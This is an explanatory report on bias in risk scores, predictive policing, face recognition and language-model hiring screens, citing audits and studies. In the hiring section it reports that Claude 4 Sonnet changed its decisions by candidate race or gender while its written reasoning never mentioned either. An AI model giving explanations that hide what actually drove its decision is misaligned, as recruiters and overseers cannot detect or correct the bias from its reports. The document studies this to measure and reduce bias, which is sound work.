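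Such gaps could be large. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. For drug offences there is good evidence that the gaps differ by race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which Black people made up an estimated 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users but 29 per cent of drug arrests.

Some researchers have therefore proposed training and testing scores on arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. Corbett-Davies and colleagues chose this label, and they point out that the racial make-up of people arrested for violence is similar to that of offenders in victims' reports.

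Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested how well arrests stand in for offenses, using nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. For assault and robbery, police generally arrested white offenders at higher rates than Black offenders. For murder and rape, the rates were similar after the researchers adjusted for state.

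Where the crimes happened explains much of this result, which seems to contradict the drug figures. Police departments whose cases involved a larger share of Black offenders made arrests less often. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, and that Black residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. They also cite a study of crimes that Black and white people committed together, in which the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. An officer could therefore be harsher towards Black suspects even in a place where most violence against Black people goes unsolved.

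Arrest records may therefore exaggerate Black people's share of drug crime and understate their share of some violent crime. The study covers only incidents that police knew about, so it can't show the full size of either error. Fogliato and colleagues also found that the estimated effect of race changed direction depending on which crimes they included. Nobody has a way to convert arrest rates into crime rates, so the true base rates in the COMPAS dispute remain unknown.

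### Is fairness as costly as it looks?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that researchers have overstated the downside of making risk scores fairer because they measured it against arrests, a biased label. If a fairer model gets more predictions of arrest wrong, some of those errors may involve people whom the police would have arrested unfairly or for something minor, and releasing them might not put anyone in danger.

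The researchers first tested whether ordinary software amplifies bias. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS rated Black defendants high risk 2.07 times as often as other defendants, counting scores of 6 and above as high risk. When the researchers trained a standard statistical model, logistic regression, on this data, it rated Black defendants high risk 2.66 times as often as others. A model that aims for the most accurate category can exaggerate a difference in its data, as a system that always guesses "man" does. But the data came from the sheriff's office and consisted of scores that COMPAS had already produced. The experiment therefore shows how another model can amplify the bias in those scores, but it doesn't measure how much bias COMPAS added to the records Northpointe used to build it.

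The researchers then adjusted their model until it rated Black and other defendants high risk at nearly the same rate. Its measured accuracy fell by 31 per cent for Black defendants and 4.5 per cent for others. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the model predicts the wrong thing, so they dispute the common view that this loss of accuracy is a necessary result of making it fairer. A judge at a bail hearing wants to know about future violence, but the COMPAS label includes any new misdemeanour or felony arrest. A person likely to be arrested for drug possession, for example, may pose very little risk of violence.

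This is a good reason not to read a drop in accuracy as a rise in crime. It is a weaker objection to the 7 per cent estimate from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who used arrests for violent crime. It also doesn't show that fairer scores would leave crime unchanged. Rating both groups high risk at the same rate corrects the label only if the groups pose about the same risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves note that reliable data on who commits crimes doesn't exist, so it is hard to prove whether fairer scores would increase crime.

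They also argue that a developer can often find a less discriminatory model without losing accuracy. For most prediction problems, many models are about equally accurate but make different mistakes about different people, which legal scholars and computer scientists call model multiplicity. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines it in RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Multiplicity gives a developer some freedom to choose a fairer model, but it also means that a prisoner's rating can depend on which of several equally good models the developer happened to pick. Chouldechova's equation still holds whichever model the developer chooses.

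### How patrols create their own evidence

Arrest records become more misleading when police use predictions to decide whom or where to watch. Chicago's police had a list of people whom an algorithm had rated likely to be involved in gun violence, as attackers or victims. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that officers allegedly treated it as a list of suspects, and that the list predicted arrests instead of involvement in shootings.

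Other software predicts places. PredPol, which Los Angeles and other American cities used, borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes. It assumed that a crime makes further crimes nearby more likely for a while, as an earthquake is followed by aftershocks:

predicted rate = usual rate in the area + sum over past incidents of θ × ω × e^(−ω × time since the incident)

Here θ sets how many further crimes each incident tends to trigger, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. The formula doesn't include residents' race or income. Its only input is recorded incidents, some of which residents report and some of which officers discover on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where they go, so each prediction affects the records used to make the next one.

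In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated predictive policing in Oakland, California. They gave PredPol's algorithm the city's historical records of drug crime and separately used public health surveys to estimate where drug users lived. When they added the crimes that extra patrols would discover to the records, the predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use and kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. If past patrols had concentrated on Black neighbourhoods, the software would continue the pattern without any data on race. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the simulation and builds on it.

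Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour stands for a neighbourhood. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the neighbourhood it stands for. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 10 per cent of days in neighbourhood A and 20 per cent of days in B. B has two thirds of the crime, so the researchers would want two thirds of the patrols to go there. The urn starts with 50 balls of each colour. The table uses average results and updates the urn only once every 1,000 days to keep the arithmetic short.

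| Round | Days in A | Days in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | B's share of balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 100 | 60% |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 40 | 120 | 66% |
| 3 | 341 | 659 | 34 | 132 | 70% |
| 4 | 302 | 698 | 30 | 140 | 73% |

After two rounds the split is almost right, but B's share keeps growing. In round 4 police find more than four times as much crime in B as in A, partly because they spend more than twice as many days there. Eventually nearly all patrols go to B. The researchers prove that this happens whenever the rates differ, even if they are as close as 10 and 11 per cent. If the rates are exactly equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, so the police never learn that the neighbourhoods are alike.

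The correction discards a larger share of the discoveries from the place that police visit more. After finding a crime, the police draw a second ball and add a new one only if the second ball is the other colour. In round 2, when 60 per cent of the balls belong to B, they would keep 40 per cent of the 120 discoveries in B, which is 48, and 60 per cent of the 40 discoveries in A, which is 24. The new balls are in the correct ratio of two to one. The same happens at any split, so the urn moves towards the correct ratio.

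Ensign and colleagues tried this on two Oakland areas with 609 and 379 past incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols. It eventually received all of them under the uncorrected urn model, but settled near the right share under the corrected one. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the uncorrected model's error but didn't remove it. The actual PredPol algorithm's predictions varied widely from one simulated year to the next. Once the researchers filtered its input in the same way, without changing the algorithm, its predictions fluctuated around the correct share.

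The correction removes only the bias that comes from where police patrol. It assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate once they arrive, and that residents everywhere are equally likely to report it. If officers stop more people in one neighbourhood than in another, or if residents don't trust the police enough to call them, the corrected system will still learn the wrong rates.

### Evidence from use

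Simulations show that a feedback loop can occur, but they don't measure how strong it is in a real city. In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham, who had helped to develop PredPol's method, and two colleagues published results from a field experiment in Los Angeles. Officers received the algorithm's predictions on some days and maps from human crime analysts on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two sets of days.

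This is evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more unequal than the existing practice did. It doesn't show that either was fair, since human analysts also work from crime records. The experiment also can't rule out a feedback loop, because police alternated the two methods in the same areas, and crimes they discovered under one method went into the records used by both.

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Scores for individuals have lasted longer. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai still describe COMPAS as widely used in 2026, and RisCanvi remains in use in Catalonia. The EU now bans some predictive policing but permits tools that assess the risk of reoffending, classing them as high-risk. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* notes that developers of such tools must guard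 against feedback loops, which can arise from labels based on new arrests.

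## Face analysis and who is in the training data

The risk-scoring software that courts use is trained on arrests, which are a poor record of crime. Face-analysis software usually has more accurate labels, because developers know who is in each photograph. Its errors depend more on whose photographs the developers collected, how they built the model and how close a resemblance they count as a match.

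### Errors hidden by an average

In 2017 several companies sold software that labelled a face as male or female. The public test sets for this software consisted mostly of light-skinned people. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined IJB-A, a test set that the US government had designed to be geographically diverse. Lighter-skinned men made up 59.4 per cent of the people in it, and darker-skinned women made up 4.4 per cent.

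The researchers built a more balanced set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose members from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. They used skin type instead of race because racial categories vary from country to country and people within one category can look very different.

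In April and May 2017, they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows how often each product got the gender wrong.

| | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the test set | 100% | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
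| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

An average counts each group in proportion to its size in the test set. For IBM, that gives:

0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 = 12.1

If the test set had the same mix of people as IJB-A, the same error rates would average about 5.1 per cent. IBM could then have advertised 95 per cent accuracy for a product that misclassified one in three darker-skinned women.

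Splitting the results by skin type alone would also have hidden much of the problem. Face++ misclassified 16.5 per cent of darker-skinned people, but almost all of those misclassified were women, and darker-skinned men were the group it classified best.

The audit found a disparity in error rates but didn't establish its cause, because the companies hadn't disclosed their training data. The African photographs tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which might explain the disparity. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore separately analysed the South African photographs, which were as sharp as the European ones and showed people with a wide range of skin colours. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women in this group and made no other errors, so photo quality can't fully explain the gap. Skin colour may not be the direct cause either. The researchers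 suggest it may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

### What the companies changed

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test and found that overall error had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. Error for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points, and the largest drop left an error rate of about 4 per cent. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon misclassified 31.37 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.50 per cent.

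The contrast suggests that companies fix a fault when someone publishes it and names them, and that their competitors don't necessarily fix the same fault in their own products. But nobody had run the test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. The three named companies also knew which test they had failed and could check new versions against it before release, so their products may have improved less on ordinary photographs than on the test.

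VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* credits the audit with a major role in Amazon, IBM and Microsoft's decisions in 2020 to halt or end sales of facial recognition to police.

### The dispute over PULSE

In June 2020 a user gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a tool from Duke University that turns blurred faces into sharp ones. It produced an image of a white man. The image started a public argument among AI researchers about where bias comes from.

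PULSE doesn't recover the original face. As Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, explain, it searches through the faces that an image generator can produce until it finds one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk. If G is the generator, z its input and DS the shrinking step, PULSE looks for a z such that

‖DS(G(z)) − blurred picture‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the largest mismatch it accepts. Very different faces can pass this test, since a picture of 16 by 16 pixels contains little information about a face of 1,024 by 1,024. The generator, Nvidia's StyleGAN, supplies the missing detail.

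Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He predicted that the same system, trained on pictures from Senegal, would make everyone look African (Clark, 2020). Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades* and was then helping to lead Google's AI ethics team, objected that "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias" (AI Incident Database). She had argued in a tutorial that month that fairness also depends on society and on how people use the technology. LeCun answered that he had meant only this case, in which the bias clearly came from the data. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, notes that his first comment could be read as being about this case or about machine learning in general.

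Menon and colleagues then tested four explanations for the bias:

- PULSE might search only a part of the generator's range that contained few people of colour. Widening or narrowing the search made no apparent difference.
- PULSE might fail to find a match for some groups, and the first version of the code returned a face even when it had failed. On a more diverse set of photographs, it succeeded for 79.2 per cent of Black people, 83.4 per cent of white people and 90.2 per cent of Latino people. The researchers judged that these gaps were not the main cause.
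- The search might miss suitable faces that the generator could produce. Starting it from many random points didn't help.
- StyleGAN itself might rarely produce people of colour. An earlier study had found that 72.6 per cent of its faces were white and 10.1 per cent Black.

The researchers concluded that the bias came mainly from StyleGAN, which supports LeCun's narrower claim. But according to an article in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the blurred Obama picture by using the same generator with a different search method. Clark warns that Klingemann's components were not exactly those of PULSE, so his result doesn't refute the researchers' tests. It does show that the training data did not make a white Obama inevitable.

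Training PULSE on Senegalese faces would have led it to misrepresent white people instead, by making them look African. The developers had also chosen the generator, and they first evaluated PULSE on photographs of celebrities, where they didn't notice the problem. Displaying several possible faces would at least have let users see that each one was a guess.

### How a model's design affects rare groups

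Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021) that designers' choices, and not only the data, can create or worsen bias in AI systems. One such choice is how long to train a model. Another is whether to use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can influence the model, but can reduce accuracy for groups with few records. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her argument that repairing the data requires developers to know in advance which characteristics will matter and to have reliable records of them, which they rarely do.

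The effect of design is easiest to see when the data stay the same. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained an image model, ResNet-18, to recognise whether celebrities had blond hair. Blond women made up 14 per cent of the training pictures and blond men 0.85 per cent. If the training objective is overall accuracy, a model that never labels a man blond lowers its score by less than one percentage point. The finished model classified 94.7 per cent of all test pictures correctly but missed 63 per cent of the blond men and 19 per cent of the blond women.

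The researchers then made the model smaller, as developers do to fit software on a phone. One method, called pruning, deletes the internal numbers closest to zero. Deleting 95 per cent of all the model's internal numbers reduced overall accuracy only to 93.4 per cent, but the errors did not increase evenly.

| | Full model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Men wrongly labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
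| Older men wrongly labelled blond | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Women wrongly labelled blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond men missed | 63% | 68% |
| Blond women missed | 19% | 27% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies bias against under-represented groups. Their results support this only for false labels, where the rate rose by half for men and doubled for older men, though from a low level. The rate of missed cases rose more for women. The full model already missed most blond men, so their rate had less room to rise.

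Compression can also help an auditor find likely problems without knowing anyone's age or gender. The researchers trained 30 full models and 30 pruned ones and picked out the photographs on which the two sets usually disagreed. Rare groups were over-represented among them.

Later work suggests the harm is avoidable. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that developers can remove up to 90 per cent of a model's internal numbers without adding bias if they prune and retrain it suitably.

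### False matches in NIST's tests

Police and border agencies use face recognition, a different kind of software that estimates whether two pictures show the same person. It can miss a true match or match pictures of two different people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures both errors in products that companies submit.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, attributes the two errors to different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph. A camera may underexpose dark skin, overexpose fair skin or sit at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because developers trained the software on too few people from a group, so it scores different people from that group as too similar. Buolamwini and Gebru cite research in which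 systems from Western and Asian countries each worked better on their own populations.

In 2019 NIST found that false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, cites an example from NIST's 2022 report. A setting that wrongly matched 1 in 25,000 pairs of Polish men aged 35 to 50 wrongly matched about 1 in 35 pairs of Nigerian women aged 65 and over.

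The industry replies that a large ratio can come from very small numbers. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives the example of a product with a false match rate of 0.1 per cent for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. That is a fair point about unlocking a phone, which compares one face with one stored picture. A police search compares a face with thousands or millions. If f is the false match rate for one comparison and N the number of pictures, the chance of at least one false match is roughly

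1 − (1 − f)^N

With 1,000 pictures of strangers from the same group, that is 10 per cent for the white man and 63 per cent for the Black woman. NIST warns that some search software doesn't follow this formula, so testers have to measure searches directly.

### The threshold in British police searches

Britain published such a measurement on 4 December 2025. Police forces there search about 19 million custody photographs, usually to identify someone from CCTV or a phone video. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, gives every stored photograph a similarity score, and the operator can set a minimum score for the photographs it returns. Raising that minimum removes false matches but also loses some true ones.

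For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnicity. Some searches were for people whose picture was in the database. In the others, the person's picture was not there, so any result was a false match.

| Threshold | True matches found | Searches with a false match, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
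|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

Lowering the threshold for a match from 0.80 to 0.70 finds fewer than one extra true match per 100 searches. It also raises the share of searches for Black women that return a stranger, from 10 per cent to 72 per cent. These strangers are people in the database who may become suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with. They usually belong to the same group as the person the police are looking for.

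Error rates also differ by race at a strict threshold. At 0.90, the software made no false matches but missed 13 per cent of true matches for Black people, 9 per cent for white people and 2 per cent for Asian people. Some of those misses also harm the public, since police use the searches to identify missing and dead people as well as suspects.

The choice of whom to search for also affects which groups the false matches involve. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the people searched for had the same ethnic and gender mix as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women were about 1 per cent of those arrested but 9 per cent of the false top matches, while white men were 69 per cent and 29 per cent respectively. These figures assume a database with equal numbers from each group, which the real one doesn't have.

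Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. They learned of it in September 2024, according to internal documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Their national council ordered a higher threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, and the council reversed the order the following month after forces complained about losing leads.

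The fall to 14 per cent doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing results would have been false matches. In the laboratory's test, even a threshold of 0.90 kept 92 per cent of true matches. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and blurred CCTV pictures may produce lower scores. To weigh missed matches against false ones, the police would need to know how many of their leads had turned out to be right.

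The Home Office and the police council refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use, but the Home Office says that the system finds more than 99 per cent of true matches at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the disparity in false matches is large. Responsibility for the setting is divided. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), the minister Sarah Jones described the Home Office as the provider of the system and police forces as the users who had to make sure they met their equality duties.

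Outsiders had little chance to object. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias despite regular contact. The Home Office points out that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake. The APCC (2025), which represents the elected commissioners who oversee the police, attributed the lack of known harm more to luck than to design.

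Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, and that Cognitec says its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias. Instead of upgrading, the Home Office bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia, and planned to test it in police work in early 2026. The Home Office says the algorithm can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that NIST's latest results placed it in the top tier for fairness on false matches.

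At a threshold of 0.85, the old software returned a stranger in 1.2 per cent of searches for Black women and in none for white women. The laboratory said the gap was not statistically significant, but only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. A test with so few can miss a difference that would affect many people over 25,000 searches a month.

Even when false match rates are equal, a system can recognise some groups more reliably than others. Some police forces use live systems that compare passers-by with a watchlist. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) reports that two studies of its system found no evidence of excessive false identifications, but that the system recognised Black men on the watchlist more reliably than any other group. A wanted Black man is therefore more likely to be caught than a wanted white man who walks past the same camera.

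## Hiring software, from Amazon's recruiting tool to language models

Recruiters often look closely only at the people software ranks highest, as police officers do when searching a face database. In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had tried to build such software for hiring and given up. A team had started work in 2014 and trained its programs on ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. The programs gave applicants one to five stars, and within about a year the company noticed that they rated women lower for technical jobs. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known symptom, a lower score for résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

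Amazon's engineers made the programs ignore that word and similar ones, but they couldn't rule out other proxies for gender. Ordinary verbs can serve as proxies. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, cite research in which women more often used "cared" or "volunteered" and men more often used "repaired" or "competed". These differences correlated with who got hired.

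The tool exposed a pattern in Amazon's records that has two possible explanations. If the programs were trained to predict who got hired, the penalty suggests that recruiters had turned down such applicants more often. If the programs were trained only to find résumés like those the company usually received, the penalty may reflect only that few women had applied. Public accounts don't settle how the team trained them.

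Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. If they had relied on it, the next round of training data would have come from the people it favoured. The engineers noticed the problem partly because "women's" is easy to recognise in a list of penalised words, whereas a small penalty on each of several hundred verbs would have been much harder to spot. The public learned of the problem only because people who had worked on the project talked to a reporter.

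### Changing only the name

Outsiders can test a screening system without seeing its training data by using a paired-résumé audit. They submit the same résumé under two names, one typical of white Americans and one typical of Black Americans, and compare the decisions. If N pairs include W in which only the white name gets through and B in which only the Black name does, the gap in percentage points is

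gap = 100 × (W − B) / N

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 24,024 pairs of applicants, each with one white name and one Black name. Only the white name got through in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Pairs in which both names got the same answer don't affect the gap. If names had made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should have divided about evenly.

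The method comes from experiments on human recruiters. Bertrand and Mullainathan's study found a gap of 3.2 percentage points between white and Black names, and a later study by Kline, Rose and Walters, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, found 1.6 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap falls between the two, but the comparison is loose because the model passed 91 per cent of all applicants, while employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study responded to fewer than one in ten. The name made little difference to an applicant's chance of passing the model's screening, but it made a proportionally larger difference to the chance of rejection, which was about 10 per cent for Black names and 8 per cent for white ones.

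### Embedding models and the choice of names

Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which turn a whole document into a vector, as word2vec does for a word. A recruiter could use such a model to rank résumés by their cosine similarity to a job description, rather than to make a yes-or-no decision on each one.

The researchers took 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, put different names at the top of the résumés and selected the 10 per cent most similar to each job description. They ran one test for each combination of model and occupation. White names did significantly better in 85.1 per cent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 per cent. Men's names did better in 51.9 per cent and women's in 11.1 per cent. White men's names beat Black men's in all 27 tests. These percentages count tests,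 so they measure how consistent the preference was but not how many places Black applicants would lose because of it.

The result also depends on which names the researchers picked. Because there are more white than Black Americans, they had chosen white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text. When they repeated the race tests with equally common names, the pattern reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9 per cent of tests and white names in 22.2 per cent. The models may have been responding to how common a name was. That would still harm Black applicants, whose names are rarer on average, but developers would need a different remedy than for a racial stereotype.

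### Fourteen chat models by release date

Gao and colleagues tested chat models. Their prompt told each model to act as a hiring manager and reply "yes" or "no" to giving one candidate a phone interview. It gave the company's name, the job title, the location and the candidate's education and work history. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured white or male names.

| Model | Released | Applicants let through | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
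|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
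| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early, and Llama 3.3 to November 2024, a month too early. The share let through comes from the race test.

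Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black names, and the other four showed no clear racial preference. Seven of those nine results remained significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most gaps were about a point or less. The researchers object to gaps in either direction because a fair screener should ignore the name.

The average gap can also be near zero even when many decisions differ between the two names. GPT-oss-120b gave the names different answers in 2,803 pairs, almost 12 per cent, but 1,382 of these favoured the white name and 1,421 the Black one. The researchers set the temperature to zero so that each model would always choose its most likely answer. Submitting identical résumés twice, as Young and Matthews did with medical cases, would show how much of the remaining variation came from the names.

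### What realistic details changed

An employer's prompt usually includes more detail about the job than Gao's did. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such details matter. In their simplest setting, they gave a model a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate, and gaps between groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

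The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates with the same résumé. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

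The gap stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted every phrase praising diversity from Meta's page, so that language seems to explain little of it. The bias also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir.

Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10 per cent of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.) In one test, changing the candidate's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. A recruiter reading these explanations would see only ordinary comments on skills and experience, and could not detect the bias from them.

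### Why the results differ

Release date alone can't explain the conflict. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models were among the best available in April 2024, yet chat models released that year favoured Black names or neither group. The claim that chat models used to favour white names is also weak, because Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023. Anzenberg and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 showed no significant differences by race or gender.

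The type of model is a better explanation. An embedding model measures how similar two documents are, and a name at the top of a résumé shifts that measurement even if the name is irrelevant to the job. Chat models have also gone through post-training, in which developers teach them to avoid prejudice. Gao and colleagues suggest that this training overcorrected in 2024 and has since moved some models towards neutrality. That would fit Gadhia and colleagues' finding that post-training put more women into a model's stories. But none of the hiring studies compared the same model before and after post-training, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Model size may matter too, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a much larger racial gap than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

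The two sets of chat results agree on direction but differ in size, and the prompt explains much of that difference. Karvonen and Marks changed the gap by several points by changing the prompt while keeping the same model. The wording of the job advertisement can also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six open models play job seekers and rate their interest in a job from 1 to 10. When the advertisement used coded exclusionary language, Black personas gave the lowest ratings, about 6.8 for both women and men.

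Even an auditor's choice of comparison can mislead. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with versions that had no name. A Gemini model rated one underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or white name. An auditor who tested only Black names against the nameless version would have mistaken the lower rating for racial bias.

All these audits give both candidates the same qualifications, so they can't show how real applicants would fare. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring-software company Eightfold, used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They removed names and other personal details, had each model score the candidates, and counted those at or above the model's median score as selected. They divided the lowest selection rate of any racial group by the highest. American regulators treat a ratio below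 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

GPT-4o's ratio was 0.77. It selected 76.6 per cent of Asian candidates, 68.5 per cent of white candidates, 65.9 per cent of Black candidates and 59.3 per cent of Native Americans. Claude 3.5's ratio was 0.68, and Eightfold's product scored 0.96. These disparities may reflect differences in experience as well as bias, and Eightfold has an interest in the comparison. Its measure of accuracy also depends on whether employers interviewed or hired each person, which can reflect the employers' own bias. Still, the results show that a model can favour Black names in a paired audit and select a smaller share of Black applicants than of white ones from a real pool.

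### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks tested four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed account of fair hiring. None was reliable once they added realistic details to the prompt, and some combinations of model, details and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points. The information a model is told not to use is still available to it, and the effect of an instruction depends on the rest of the prompt, so an employer would have to test every combination it might use.

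The researchers therefore changed the model's internal numbers, called activations, which it computes as it reads. Their method resembles Bolukbasi's correction of word vectors. At each of the model's layers, or stages of processing, it works as follows for race:

1. Feed the model short texts about white and Black people and record the average activations for each group, r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its usual variation and scale the result to length 1. This gives a race direction, u.
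3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₁ · u + r₂ · u).
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

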